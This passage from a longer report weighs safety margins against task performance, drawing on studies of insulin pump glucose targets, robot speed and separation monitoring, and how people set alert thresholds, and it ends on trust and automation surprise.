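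The patient is the operator here, and the glucose target is the setting. A higher target gives a larger safety margin because it keeps glucose further from the dangerous low range. Doctors count glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) as too low, and call time spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL "time in range". *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* lists the usual goals for people who are not pregnant: more than 70% of the time in range, less than 4% below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day.

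Time in range is the equivalent of task progress here, although losing it is also a harm. Forlenza and colleagues cite evidence that each additional five percentage points of time in range brings clinically significant benefits. A patient who raises the target therefore trades an immediate danger for a slower one.

### What each target costs

A comparison across a wide range of targets comes from Ware, Bergford and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*. They analysed a year of data from 8,604 users of CamAPS FX, a smartphone app that controls an insulin pump. Its default target is 105 mg/dL, but users can choose anything from 80 to 198 and set a different value for each half-hour of the day. The researchers matched every sensor reading to the target in force at that moment, so one person could contribute to several rows:

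| Target (mg/dL) | Users | Mean time in range | Median time below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–89 | 378 | 81% | 4.5% |
| 90–99 | 1,407 | 77% | 3.0% |
| 100–119 | 6,038 | 72% | 2.2% |
| 120–139 | 2,820 | 69% | 1.7% |
| 140–159 | 1,167 | 64% | 1.4% |
| 160–179 | 392 | 60% | 0.9% |
| 180–199 | 230 | 54% | 0.8% |

From the lowest target band to the one that contains the default, users lost 9 percentage points of time in range and avoided 2.3 points of time with low glucose, or about 4 points lost for each point avoided. From there to the highest band, they lost another 18 points and avoided only 1.4, or about 13 lost for each point avoided. The last step alone reduced time in range by almost an hour and a half per day and time with low glucose by a minute or two. These ratios are approximate because they combine averages with medians, but users clearly lose more time in range for each point of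 low glucose avoided as the target rises.

Two of the rows narrowly miss one of the usual goals. Users with targets below 90 mg/dL spent more than 4% of the time too low. Ware and colleagues suggest keeping such targets for special cases such as pregnancy. For users with targets between 120 and 139 mg/dL, time in range dropped to just under 70%.

The target seems to have had less influence on the most dangerous events. Users had 11 episodes of severe low glucose in more than 500,000 days of use. Four happened at targets below 100 mg/dL, which accounted for about 12% of the days, but 11 events are too few to establish that the rate was higher at those targets. Seven of the 11 appeared to follow an overdose that the user had given by hand, which a higher target does not prevent.

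### When people choose their own target

The users in the table chose their own targets, so the rows compare different people as well as different settings. Children aged 2 to 6 made up about 10% of the users with a target of 100–119, but 23% of those with a target of 140–159. Their glucose is hard to control. Even at 100–119, they were in range only 65% of the time and too low 3.6% of the time, while users aged 66 and over were in range 70% of the time and too low 0.4% of the time at the much more cautious 140–159. The pooled table therefore mixes age groups with different trade-offs between time in range and time too low.

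The mix of people in each row makes the trade-off for caution look worse than it is. People who often have low glucose have a reason to pick a high target, so their lows are counted in the rows for higher targets and hide some of the protection those targets give. If their glucose also goes too high more often than other people's, they lower the time in range in those rows too.

Comparing users of similar age removes part of this bias. Among adults aged 23 to 65, time in range was 4 points lower at 120–139 than at 100–119, and low glucose was 0.7 points lower, a ratio of nearly 6 to 1. Among the youngest children, the differences were 1 point and 0.6 points, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. Rounding makes the children's ratio very uncertain, but a lower ratio is plausible because someone whose glucose is often too low has more lows to avoid.

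A smaller analysis found a similarly small loss of time in range from a modest increase in caution, in a group with many young children. Fattah, Boughton and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Applying Personal Glucose Targets in a Closed-Loop System*, pooled 185 CamAPS FX users from five trials, 73 of them aged 1 to 7. Compared with the default, targets of 117–126 mg/dL were associated with 3.2 percentage points less time in range and 1.85 points less time with low glucose. For targets of 126–135 mg/dL, the reductions were 10.8 and 2.68 points. The first increase in caution therefore meant losing about 1.7 points of time in range for each point of low glucose avoided, and the second meant losing about 9.

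These users had also chosen their own targets, and this self-selection can greatly distort results in small groups. Among trial participants aged 60 and over, time in range was 84.8% in the 117–126 mg/dL target band and 59.5% in the next band up. A 9 mg/dL change in target is very unlikely to explain that gap alone. Only seven people of all ages contributed to the upper band, so the 59.5% probably reflects one or two people with poorly controlled glucose.

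The rows also differ in more than age. A patient may raise the target before exercise or after several consecutive lows, so high targets may coincide with the riskiest hours. In Ware and colleagues' data, the youngest children had more low glucose at night in the highest target band than in the band below it. A higher target makes the algorithm give less insulin, so it is unlikely to have caused the additional lows. Families may have chosen it for nights when they expected lows.

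### The same people at two targets

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by assigning the targets and having each person use more than one. Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022), in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, had 157 adolescents and adults use targets of 100 and 120 mg/dL for about 45 days each. Time in range averaged 75.4% at the 100 target and 74.5% over both periods. If the periods count equally, it was roughly 73.6% at 120, so the more cautious target reduced time in range by a little under two percentage points.

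In an earlier trial, which Carlson and colleagues cite, Collyns and colleagues found a seven-point gap between 51 people at 100 mg/dL and 23 people at 120 mg/dL. Self-selection could explain part of the difference between the trials, but they also differed in length and participants.

Carlson and colleagues report low glucose separately for each target only in subgroups. Among people whose pump assumed that a dose stops working after two hours, time in range was 78.8% at the 100 mg/dL target and 75.0% at the 120 mg/dL target, and time below 70 mg/dL was 2.6% and 1.9%. At the higher target, time in range was about 5 percentage points lower for each percentage point less time below 70 mg/dL, close to the ratio for adult CamAPS FX users. The subgroups had only 29 and 26 people, and the order of the targets was not random.

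The trial by Forlenza and colleagues shows how a short comparison can mislead. In it, 18 children and 18 adults used glucose targets of 130, 140 and 150 mg/dL for about three days each, then chose their own targets between 110 and 150 for five days. Children spent less time in range at 130 (61.5%) than at 140 (64.8%), and adults did better at 130 than those who later chose 110. Everyone used 130 first, with a new pump whose algorithm doses conservatively until the first replacement, and the trial ran over the winter holidays. Three days were also too few to average out the effects of meals and exercise. At night, when people neither eat nor exercise, the children's mean glucose was lower at the lowest target (152 mg/dL) than at the highest (181 mg/dL), as expected.

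### Changes that cost no safety

The two-hour assumption in Carlson's subgroups refers to a separate setting, active insulin time, which the algorithm uses to estimate how much insulin from earlier doses is still working. A longer time raises that estimate, so the algorithm gives smaller corrections. A long active insulin time may lie below the curve, even though smaller corrections seem cautious.

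Bassi, Spacco and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*, followed 91 children and young adults who switched to a target of 100 mg/dL and an active insulin time of two hours. Most already had the 100 target and only shortened the insulin time, usually from three hours. After three months, time in range had risen from 71.9% to 75.0%. Time between 54 and 69 mg/dL rose from 1.63% to 1.71%, and time below 54 from 0.30% to 0.35%, but neither increase was statistically significant. For these patients, the third hour of active insulin time seems to have reduced time in range by about 43 minutes per day, with no detectable protection against low glucose.

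However, the study had no control group, and the clinic offered the switch only to people without a known problem with low glucose. The study also included only people who kept the new settings, so anyone who switched back because of lows would be missing. People who have frequent lows may still need the longer time.

A better algorithm can improve task progress without reducing safety. In a randomised trial called FLAIR, 113 adolescents and young adults spent 12 weeks with an older MiniMed algorithm and 12 weeks with a newer one that also gives automatic correction doses. Carlson and colleagues report that participants' glucose was in range 63% of the time with the older algorithm and 67% with the newer one. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the time glucose was too low was similar. Gaining the same four percentage points by lowering the glucose target would normally have meant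 more lows.

### Robots that slow down near people

In a factory, a robot's protective distance depends on how far the person and the robot can move before the robot has stopped. If they approach each other head-on, the distance is

$$d = v_h\,(t_r+t_s) + v_r\,t_r + b + c$$

where *v<sub>h</sub>* is the person's speed, *v<sub>r</sub>* the robot's, *t<sub>r</sub>* the reaction time of the sensors and controller, *t<sub>s</sub>* the stopping time, *b* the braking distance and *c* an allowance for sensor error. Suppose a person walks at 2 m/s towards a robot arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres. Ignoring sensor error, the arm needs 1.05 metres. At half the speed and with the same braking it needs only 0.59 metres, because it stops sooner and covers less ground. If the sensors take 0.2 seconds longer to react, the distance at full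 speed grows to 1.65 metres.

An engineer can use the calculation in two ways. With a fixed zone, the robot stops as soon as anyone enters, wherever the arm is. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps working but slows down or stops depending on its distance from the person. Pereira, Baumann and colleagues compared the two in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, randomly assigning 28 people to one or the other. The participants put together a jigsaw puzzle 12 times over three days. The pieces lay at the base of a working robot arm, so participants had to enter its workspace for every piece.

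For the fixed zone, the researchers assumed that a person moves at no more than 2 m/s. Their robot needed 12 milliseconds to react and up to 174 to stop, which gave a distance of 37 centimetres. At every step, the robot with speed and separation monitoring checked a short plan made up of its next movement and a full stop. It carried out the movement only if it could finish the stop before a person could reach the robot. Otherwise it braked along its path, using the stop it had checked one step earlier.

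The monitored robot lost a median of 36 seconds per trial to slowing and stopping, 36% less than the 57 seconds lost by the robot with the fixed zone. The advantage was about as large on the last day as on the first. One participant watched which way the arm was moving and took pieces from the other side, which would not have helped with a fixed zone.

Since both methods stop the robot before contact, the fixed zone lay below the curve in this task. But monitoring would increase a factory's output only if the factory had been waiting for the robot. The participants' own work took 137 seconds with monitoring and 129 with the fixed zone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result also depends on very fast sensing from a motion-capture system that tracked markers on each person. With slower sensors, the monitored robot would have to slow down earlier and lose some of its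 advantage.

After 12 trials, the fixed-zone group rated the robot as safer than the monitoring group did, perhaps because their robot stopped earlier and further away. In the monitoring group, 6 of 15 people said they needed more time to adapt to the robot, compared with 1 of 13 in the fixed-zone group.

### Can more caution make a system less safe?

A simulated trade-off curve assumes that people leave the protection on and work as before. In practice, an operator might switch off a robot that keeps stopping, bypass its sensors or rush to make up for lost time, so greater caution could lead to more accidents.

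A strict setting can lead to more collisions than a moderate one if operators switch it off for even a small part of a shift. Suppose a robot has two collisions per 1,000 hours at the moderate setting, one at the strict setting and 20 with its protection off. If operators never switch off the moderate setting but switch off the strict one for a fraction *q* of the time, the strict setting leads to 1 + 19*q* collisions per 1,000 hours. This exceeds the moderate setting's rate once *q* is above about 5%, or roughly 25 minutes in an eight-hour shift. The threshold is lower if the strict setting prevents fewer additional collisions. Engineers comparing settings therefore also need to record how long each one stays switched on.

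There is little evidence that workers keep away from a robot to avoid triggering its slowdown. In *You Can Go Your Own Way, but Keep Me Informed*, San Martina, Kildal and Lazkano write that this sometimes happens, but they offer no data or source. The behaviour is also not obviously dangerous, since a worker who stays further away is less likely to be hit, although detours and awkward reaches could bring other risks. Their pilot study tested an alternative in which the robot kept its speed and a headset showed eight participants where the danger was. Two of them entered the innermost zone once each, for about a second or less. With eight people and no comparison group, the study cannot show which arrangement is safer.

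Pereira and colleagues found little sign of the irritation that might lead to workarounds. Only one person in each group agreed, and only mildly, that it was annoying when the robot waited for them. But these were volunteers doing a puzzle, told to work quickly without rushing, and workers with production targets might react differently. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely driven ground robots, mentions that operators may override a robot's warnings based on experience, but it doesn't measure how often they do so.

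Two sets of insulin pump data do not support the idea that high glucose targets lead to hurried compensation, in which patients add insulin by hand to bring down high glucose and end up too low. In the trial by Forlenza and colleagues, adults gave themselves 8.0 doses a day on the automated system, mostly at the high assigned targets, compared with 5.8 before. But a new dose calculator or holiday meals could also explain the extra doses, and episodes below 54 mg/dL fell by about 80%. In the CamAPS FX data, only 2 of the 11 severe lows occurred at targets above 120 mg/dL, which accounted for about a quarter of the days.

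There is better evidence that people abandon a system whose safeguards interrupt them too often. Carlson and colleagues report that some users of the older MiniMed 670G gave it up because it often asked them to calibrate the sensor and often dropped out of automatic mode. Both interruptions can protect a patient from doses based on a doubtful reading, but someone who stops using the system loses all of its protection. In the main trials of that pump, adolescents spent a median of 76% of the time in automatic mode and adults 88%. In Carlson's trial of the newer algorithm, which was designed to drop out less often, the averages were 94% for adolescents and 95% for adults. The trials had different participants, so fewer interruptions may not account for the whole increase.

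## Can operators find the right setting?

For the inspection robot, the best threshold depended on the cost of a collision. An engineer can calculate that threshold from a record of past approaches, but a supervisor usually has only a slider and her own impression of how often the robot stops unnecessarily. In experiments, people mostly moved thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, and they responded least to changes in the costs of errors.

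### The best threshold

Suppose the robot will hit something with probability *p* if it drives on. If it stops, it wastes the cost of a needless stop, *C*<sub>stop</sub>, with probability 1 − *p*. If it drives on, it incurs the cost of a collision, *C*<sub>hit</sub>, with probability *p*. Stopping is cheaper on average when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{stop}}+C_{\text{hit}}}$$

If a stop causes a one-minute delay and a collision causes a 20-minute delay, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a collision is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a collision causes an hour's delay, the robot should stop whenever the probability is above 1/61, or about 1.6%.

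Many detectors do not produce a probability. They measure something, such as the density of a material, and the same reading can come from a dangerous case or a harmless one. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1940s to analyse such decisions, describes the threshold by a likelihood ratio *β*. This is how many times more likely the reading at the threshold is in a dangerous case than in a harmless one. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for its best value:

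$$\beta^{*}=\frac{1-P}{P}\times\frac{\text{extra cost of a false alarm}}{\text{extra cost of a missed hazard}}$$

*P* is the share of cases in which the hazard is present, so the first fraction is the number of harmless cases for each dangerous one. The extra cost of each error is how much worse it is than the correct decision in the same situation. A higher *β* means fewer alarms and therefore a smaller safety margin. The best threshold is higher when hazards are rarer or false alarms have worse consequences, and lower when missed hazards have worse consequences.

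In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010) tested whether people can find this value. In their first experiment, either 15% or 85% of products were faulty. Participants lost 50 points for one kind of error and 120 for the other, and lost none for correct decisions. With 15% faulty, there are 5.67 intact products for each faulty one. The best *β* is then 5.67 × 50/120, or about 2.4, if missing a fault loses more points, and 5.67 × 120/50, or about 13.6, if a false alarm does.

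The experiment used the natural logarithm of *β*, which is zero when a reading is equally likely to come from a faulty or an intact product. On this scale, the two best thresholds are 0.9 and 2.6. When 85% of products are faulty, they are −2.6 if misses cost more and −0.9 if false alarms cost more. Reversing the costs should therefore move the threshold by about 1.7, and changing the fault rate should move it by about 3.5.

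### Students set a fault detector

The participants were 72 industrial engineering students. A simulated detector compared each product with the threshold the student had chosen and showed a red light for "faulty" or a green one for "intact". The student then decided whether to produce the item. Since the light was the only information the student had about each product, the best policy was to follow it every time.

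After a practice batch, each student worked through four batches of 40 products, one for each combination of fault rate and penalties, and could change the threshold after every ten products. The fault rate and the penalties stayed on the screen. After each decision, the student learned whether it was right and how many points they lost for it. Students could earn up to about $7 depending on their score.

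Three groups tried out thresholds with different information. One group saw predictive values, meaning how likely a product is to be faulty after a red light and intact after a green one. Another saw the detector's hit and false-alarm rates, meaning the shares of faulty and intact products it would flag. The third group saw neither.

Students lost an average of 8.67 points per product with predictive values, 9.87 with hit and false-alarm rates, and 11.75 with neither. Only the difference between 8.67 and 11.75 was statistically significant. The detector's reported properties imply that a student who always chose the best threshold and followed the light would have lost about 5 points per product. Students went against the light in 5 to 10% of cases, so their threshold settings don't account for all of the extra loss.

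Averaged over all groups, the threshold moved by 1.9 when the fault rate changed, roughly half the correct distance. It moved by less than 0.5 when the costs changed, roughly a quarter of the correct distance. Psychologists call this insufficient adjustment "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar list earlier examples from factory inspection, dental X-ray reading and military target detection.

The second experiment, with 57 students, compared changes in fault rate and cost more directly. It began from a fault rate of 30% and expensive false alarms, for which the best threshold is 1.7. Botzer and colleagues then changed either the fault rate or the costs, so that each change moved the best threshold to the same value, −0.9. The table gives the average settings from both experiments for the two groups that saw additional information:

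| Experiment | Fault rate | More expensive error | Best ln *β* | Set with predictive values | Set with hit and false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | miss | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| First | 15% | false alarm | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| First | 85% | miss | −2.6 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| First | 85% | false alarm | −0.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| Second | 30% | false alarm | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Second | 30% | miss | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
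| Second | 85% | false alarm | −0.9 | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Students who saw predictive values responded well to the fault rate but hardly to the costs. Their settings were close to 1.7 at a fault rate of 15% and −1.7 at 85%, which is what someone would choose if they ignored the costs and tried to be right as often as possible. When the costs changed in the second experiment, the group that saw hit and false-alarm rates came closer to the new best setting.

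The students' explanations suggest a reason. Many said they had looked for a threshold that made one of the two displayed percentages about 95% and the other about 85%. That rule fails when the best threshold requires a lower percentage. When 15% of products were faulty and a missed fault cost more than twice as much as a false alarm, about 28% of red lights would be wrong at the best threshold, but students who could see this percentage chose a threshold at which only 18% were wrong.

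In the second experiment, students lost an average of 7.48 points when given predictive values, 9.5 when given hit and false-alarm rates, and 12.76 when given neither. This time both informed groups did significantly better than the uninformed one. But students given predictive values also followed the light more often than the uninformed group, in 97% of cases compared with 92%, so some of their advantage may have come from trusting the light rather than from setting a better threshold.

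### How much does a wrong threshold cost?

In an earlier experiment that Botzer and colleagues describe, Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998) also let people adjust the threshold of a warning. Participants moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. Even so, they performed nearly as well as participants whose system set the best threshold automatically.

These results are compatible because expected losses often change little near the best threshold. When 15% of products are faulty and misses carry a large penalty, the best threshold for Botzer's detector is 0.9, with an expected loss of 5.6 points per product. The expected loss is 6.4 at a threshold of 0 and 6.3 at 1.7, so a student who chose either would lose less than one additional point per product.

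Larger errors in the setting are more serious. With the same fault rate but a heavy penalty for false alarms, the expected loss is 4.3 points at the best threshold of 2.6 and 11.6 points at 0. A person who leaves the threshold at 0, the middle of the scale, therefore loses nearly three times as much as necessary, although that setting is almost the best possible in the other situation. An operator may manage with an approximate setting, but she has to notice when conditions call for a very different one.

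### When a person makes the final decision

The formula gives the best threshold for a detector that triggers an action by itself, such as stopping a robot. When the detector only warns an operator, she also has her own view of the situation, so a good threshold depends on what she does when the warning sounds and when it doesn't.

Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which danger is present half the time, a person and a warning system are equally good at recognising it, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Without the system, the person should act when her own observation makes danger at least 33% likely. If the system gives a warning, her threshold should drop to 21%, because the warning is additional evidence. If it stays silent, her threshold should rise to 58%. Changing the system's threshold changes how much evidence a warning or a silence provides, so her thresholds for acting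 after each should change too.

Even when a person uses a system ideally, combining the two helps much less if one is far better than the other. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations measure detection by sensitivity, which is the distance between typical readings in dangerous and harmless cases, in standard deviations. Two detectors with a sensitivity of 1 reach about 1.3 together, but a system with a sensitivity of 2 and a person with a sensitivity of 1 reach only 2.06. In the second case, a person who gives her own judgement too much weight would make the result worse than the system's alone.

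Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2000), in *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, compared two warning thresholds in a driving simulator. Drivers earned money for safe decisions about overtaking, and a system warned them when the gap was probably too small. With the threshold from the single-detector formula, the system caught every dangerous gap but gave frequent false alarms. With a threshold calculated for the driver and the system together, it missed some dangerous gaps but gave no false alarms, and drivers performed best. With the single-detector threshold, four of the ten drivers occasionally ignored a warning and made a risky attempt, possibly because of earlier false alarms. Still, they did better with that threshold than with no warnings.

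The best threshold may also differ between people. A novice driver may need an early collision warning because he misses more dangers, but he may be safer with fewer warnings if he brakes sharply at every false alarm. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) use this example in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* to explain why designers have to test a system with its actual users.

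Their own experiment used a simulated spell-checker. Each of 47 participants corrected two easy and two difficult passages, using a more sensitive version of the tool for one passage of each kind and a less sensitive version for the other. In an easy passage, the more sensitive version marked all 13 misspellings and nine correct words. The less sensitive version missed six misspellings and marked three correct words, so each version made nine mistakes.

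On easy passages, the stronger half of the participants left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive version, while the weaker half did better with the less sensitive one. On difficult passages, the weaker half did better with the sensitive version, and the stronger half did almost equally well with either. So the best setting for a tool could depend on both the user and the text.

The evidence for this pattern is moderate. Gadala and colleagues ran eight tests of whether the better version depended on ability alone, and only one was significant, at *p* = 0.04. That test measured ability by the errors people made in the same passages. When they considered ability and difficulty together, three of four tests were significant.

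Afterwards, 35 participants said which version they preferred. They did not reliably choose the one that had helped them more, and neither better spellers nor people for whom the versions differed more chose better. But participants in this study did not set a threshold and received no scores to compare. With 35 answers, the test could also have missed a modest ability to choose well.

### What experience does not reveal

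Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that users are unlikely to choose good settings because they often cannot identify the best one. They say that users react strongly to false alarms, which makes it hard to judge the correct threshold, and that users have difficulty collecting the information they need to choose it.

Rare hazards make both problems worse. Suppose the supervisor shrinks her robot's safety distance and it then completes 1,000 runs without a collision. If the true rate were 3 collisions per 1,000 runs, a clean record like this would have a probability of

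$$(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx 5\%$$

At the usual 95% confidence level, 1,000 runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, an operator would still have a 37% chance of seeing no collisions in 1,000 runs. These figures assume that the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a collision.

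Comparing two settings takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a change raised the collision rate from 1 to 2 per 1,000 runs, the supervisor would need roughly 23,500 runs at each setting, or more than three years per setting at 20 runs a day. She needs only about 50 runs at each setting to detect that the share of runs with a needless stop has fallen from 25% to 5%. She can therefore see within days that a smaller margin has reduced needless stops, but may not detect a rise in collisions for years.

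Automatic interventions also hide part of the evidence. When the robot stops in front of a glass door, nobody sees the collision that would have followed. The supervisor may count a justified stop as needless, especially if she has not noticed the glass. A supervisor who adjusts the setting based on these impressions will tend to make the margin too small.

Even an accurate count of false alarms can mislead an operator. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that most warnings are false when danger is rare, even with a very sensitive detector and a strict threshold. For example, a detector might recognise 99% of hazards and give a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 cases contain 100 hazards. The detector catches 99 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so only 9% of its warnings are right. Those warnings are still worth acting on if a missed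 hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, because the best policy is then to act whenever the probability of danger is above 0.1%.

Operators can sometimes learn from mild events that happen often. Insulin pump users with targets of 100–119 mg/dL spend about 2% of their time with low glucose, so they can soon notice whether a new target makes lows more common. Severe lows are far too rare to learn from, since Ware and colleagues found only 11 in over 500,000 days of use, or about one every 125 years. Someone supervising a robot could similarly watch how close it comes to obstacles instead of waiting for a collision. Mild events are a useful guide only if they have the same causes as severe ones. Most of the 11 severe lows appeared to follow a manual overdose of insulin, which ordinary lows under automatic control would not have predicted.

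### What operators know

Designers also lack information, because they choose a default before they know the building, the patient or the job. The person on site may know that the default doesn't fit. In *Alarm Management in Intensive Care*, a study based partly on interviews, nurses consulted physicians and adjusted alarm thresholds to each patient's condition to avoid unnecessary alarms. Botzer and colleagues give the example of children's intensive care, where the normal heart rate depends on age, so a single threshold for all patients can cause excessive alarms for some.

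Staff notice when they cannot make such changes. *Qualitative Exploration of Anesthesia Providers' Perceptions Regarding Philips Visual Patient Avatar* collected comments on a monitor that shows a patient's condition as an animated figure. The hospital department had fixed the alarm limits, and 33 of the 163 comments were about not being able to adjust them. One participant wrote that in chest surgery, a figure turning blue at an oxygen saturation of 92% was often more confusing than helpful.

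A few well-founded threshold changes can remove many alerts. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* examined the 25 patients who triggered the most alerts in a home-monitoring programme. For three of them, staff could change the thresholds on medical grounds, for instance to accept a low heart rate that caused no symptoms. These changes would have removed 265 alerts that staff had processed by hand.

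Operators also know about costs that no sensor measures. The supervisor knows whether a ten-minute delay matters today and whether the robot is working next to cheap shelving or an expensive machine. She may be the best source for the formula's cost ratio, even if she is the worst for its hazard rate. But knowing the costs doesn't guarantee that a person will set the right threshold. The students in Botzer's experiments were given the costs and still gave them too little weight.

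*Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019) offers more favourable evidence. In a simulated computer-security task, some participants chose their own threshold and others had a fixed low one, which produced many false alarms. Those who chose their own followed the alarms more often, performed better, and reported more trust and less workload.

Participants generally preferred high thresholds, which give fewer alarms. Their improvement may therefore have come from the higher threshold, and if so, a better fixed setting could have produced the same improvement without letting them choose. To separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of choosing it, researchers would have to give a comparison group the thresholds that other people had chosen. Participants who were more willing to take financial risks also chose higher thresholds, so two operators facing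 the same hazard may choose different margins because of their temperament.

Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002), as summarised by Botzer and colleagues, compared users of forecasting software who could change the display and the forecasting model with users who could not. Those who could were more satisfied, but overall they forecast no better, because some chose inferior models. Those who chose accurate models did better than people who were given the same models without a choice. Choosing may therefore improve how people use a system, if they choose well.

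### From students to trained operators

Botzer's students had advantages that operators rarely have. They knew the exact fault rate and the exact costs. They learned the result of every decision within seconds, and faults were common enough to appear in every batch. They had also taken statistics courses and were familiar with quality control. If people set poor thresholds under these conditions, the task is unlikely to be easier when the hazard rate is unknown and accidents are years apart.

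Trained operators may recognise dangerous situations that a general fault rate does not describe. They have months to adjust a setting, and their errors can have far worse consequences than losing a few points. Experience may also correct some habits, such as the students' preference for values near 95%. We can therefore infer little from the size of the students' errors about how far a nurse's or pilot's setting will be from the best one. The tendency to respond too weakly to the consequences of errors seems more likely to carry over to trained operators, since researchers have found it in several kinds of task.

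No recent study seems to have repeated these experiments with trained operators, though one may exist in a specialist field. In one recent study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep specialists used software that marks brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. The researchers chose the threshold themselves and set it to favour catching every event, since the specialists could discard false ones. Seven of the eight specialists were willing to adopt the software with minor changes or none. But the study compared explanations and the timing of the assistance, not thresholds, so it does not show whether the specialists would have chosen a better threshold.

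### What to show a person who sets a threshold

A useful display lets the operator see the consequences of a setting before she chooses it. The inspection robot's record of 100 approaches provides an example. The last two columns add up the time lost to collisions and needless stops, with one minute for each needless stop:

| Threshold | Stops that were justified | Collisions | Time lost if a collision costs 20 minutes | Time lost if a collision costs 60 minutes |
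|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 55% | 4 | 85 min | 245 min |
| 0.3 | 26% | 1 | 45 min | 85 min |
| 0.1 | 14% | 0 | 60 min | 60 min |

The 0.6 setting is the worst of the three at either collision cost, but a supervisor who sees only the share of justified stops will probably choose it, because most stops at that setting are justified. Predictive values leave out the cost of a miss, which was also their weakness for Botzer's students. If the supervisor can enter the cost of a collision and see the total cost, she doesn't have to combine probabilities and costs in her head.

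The risk of misreading is greatest for rare hazards. Botzer and colleagues warn that people who see predictive values may choose extremely high thresholds when fewer than one product in 1,000 is faulty. At a fault rate of 1 in 1,000, if a user insisted that at least 80% of red lights be correct, their detector would catch only about 4% of the faults. They note that nobody has tested whether people would choose such thresholds. A designer can reduce the danger by showing the numbers of missed hazards and false alarms side by side.

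Counts may also be easier to understand than percentages. Botzer and colleagues cite several studies in which people were better at working out predictive values from counts of cases than from probabilities. The supervisor's screen could show that, in the last 100 approaches, a threshold of 0.3 would have stopped the robot 34 times, 25 of them needlessly, and allowed one collision.

To produce such numbers, software has to replay past cases with the new threshold, as in Herrmann's example of the industrial pump. The home-monitoring study did this for 2,025 blood pressure alerts. Raising one limit by 5 millimetres of mercury would have cut alerts by 47%, and raising another by 10 would have cut them by 54%, more than most people would guess from such small changes. The researchers judged that the medical consequences would be limited.

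A replay can test a threshold only on the hazards in the robot's record. That record contains ten hazards, and the threshold of 0.1 caught all of them. A threshold that misses a quarter of hazards would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a miss rate that high. A display that shows "0 collisions" without the number of hazards would make the setting look safer than the evidence supports.

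Some organisations instead review settings after the fact. In *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings*, cancer care teams first set alert thresholds by clinical judgement, then tracked the number of alerts on a dashboard. The dashboard made it easy to spot many false alarms for pain on the day after surgery, which is normal, and the teams switched off alerts for certain questions during the first days. To check whether the change was safe, a team would also need to follow the patients whose answers no longer triggered an alert and count the complications it discovered late.

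Botzer and colleagues recommend that the system calculate the threshold itself when the hazard rate and the costs are known, and that operators adjust it manually only when the system cannot calculate it. A compromise is to offer a few presets whose consequences engineers have already measured. Operators can then respond to local conditions without being able to choose an extreme threshold that nobody has tested.

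## How do abrupt or unexpected interventions affect trust and control?

The size of the safety margin determines when the system has to act, but the way it intervenes also affects what the operator thinks of the system and whether she keeps it on. An operator might be happy to work with a robot that slows down over several metres before a wall but switch off one that halts at the last moment, even though both keep the same distance from the wall.

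### Trust, reliance and control

Trust is an attitude, the operator's belief that the system will do its job. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), participants rated their trust on a six-item scale after each driving video, and their ratings depended strongly on the system's accuracy.

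Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. An operator's reliance is justified if the system's record makes that the better choice. To measure justified reliance, researchers need to know both what the operator did and what she should have done. For example, the students who used Botzer's fault detector should have followed its light every time, so they relied on it too little whenever they went against it.

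People's reliance on an automated system can differ from their trust in it because they also act for other reasons. A driver may take over from an automated car because she distrusts it or because she enjoys driving. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), an online driving study, therefore recorded when participants took over and asked them about their trust after each intersection.

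Actual control is the extent to which the machine does what the operator commands. Oh and colleagues measured it in their racing simulator by comparing the driver's steering, throttle and brake inputs with the inputs the car received after filtering. They measured the driver's feeling of control with two statements, one about being in control throughout the race and one about times when the vehicle did not do what the driver wanted. A driver who doesn't notice small corrections can feel fully in control while a filter changes many of her commands.

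### Automation surprise

An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something that the operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. According to *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), this usually happens when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives little feedback about what it is doing or will do next. Automatic interventions are prone to causing surprise because the operator does not request them. All three conditions apply if a robot halts in front of a glass door that the supervisor has not seen and its display gives no reason.

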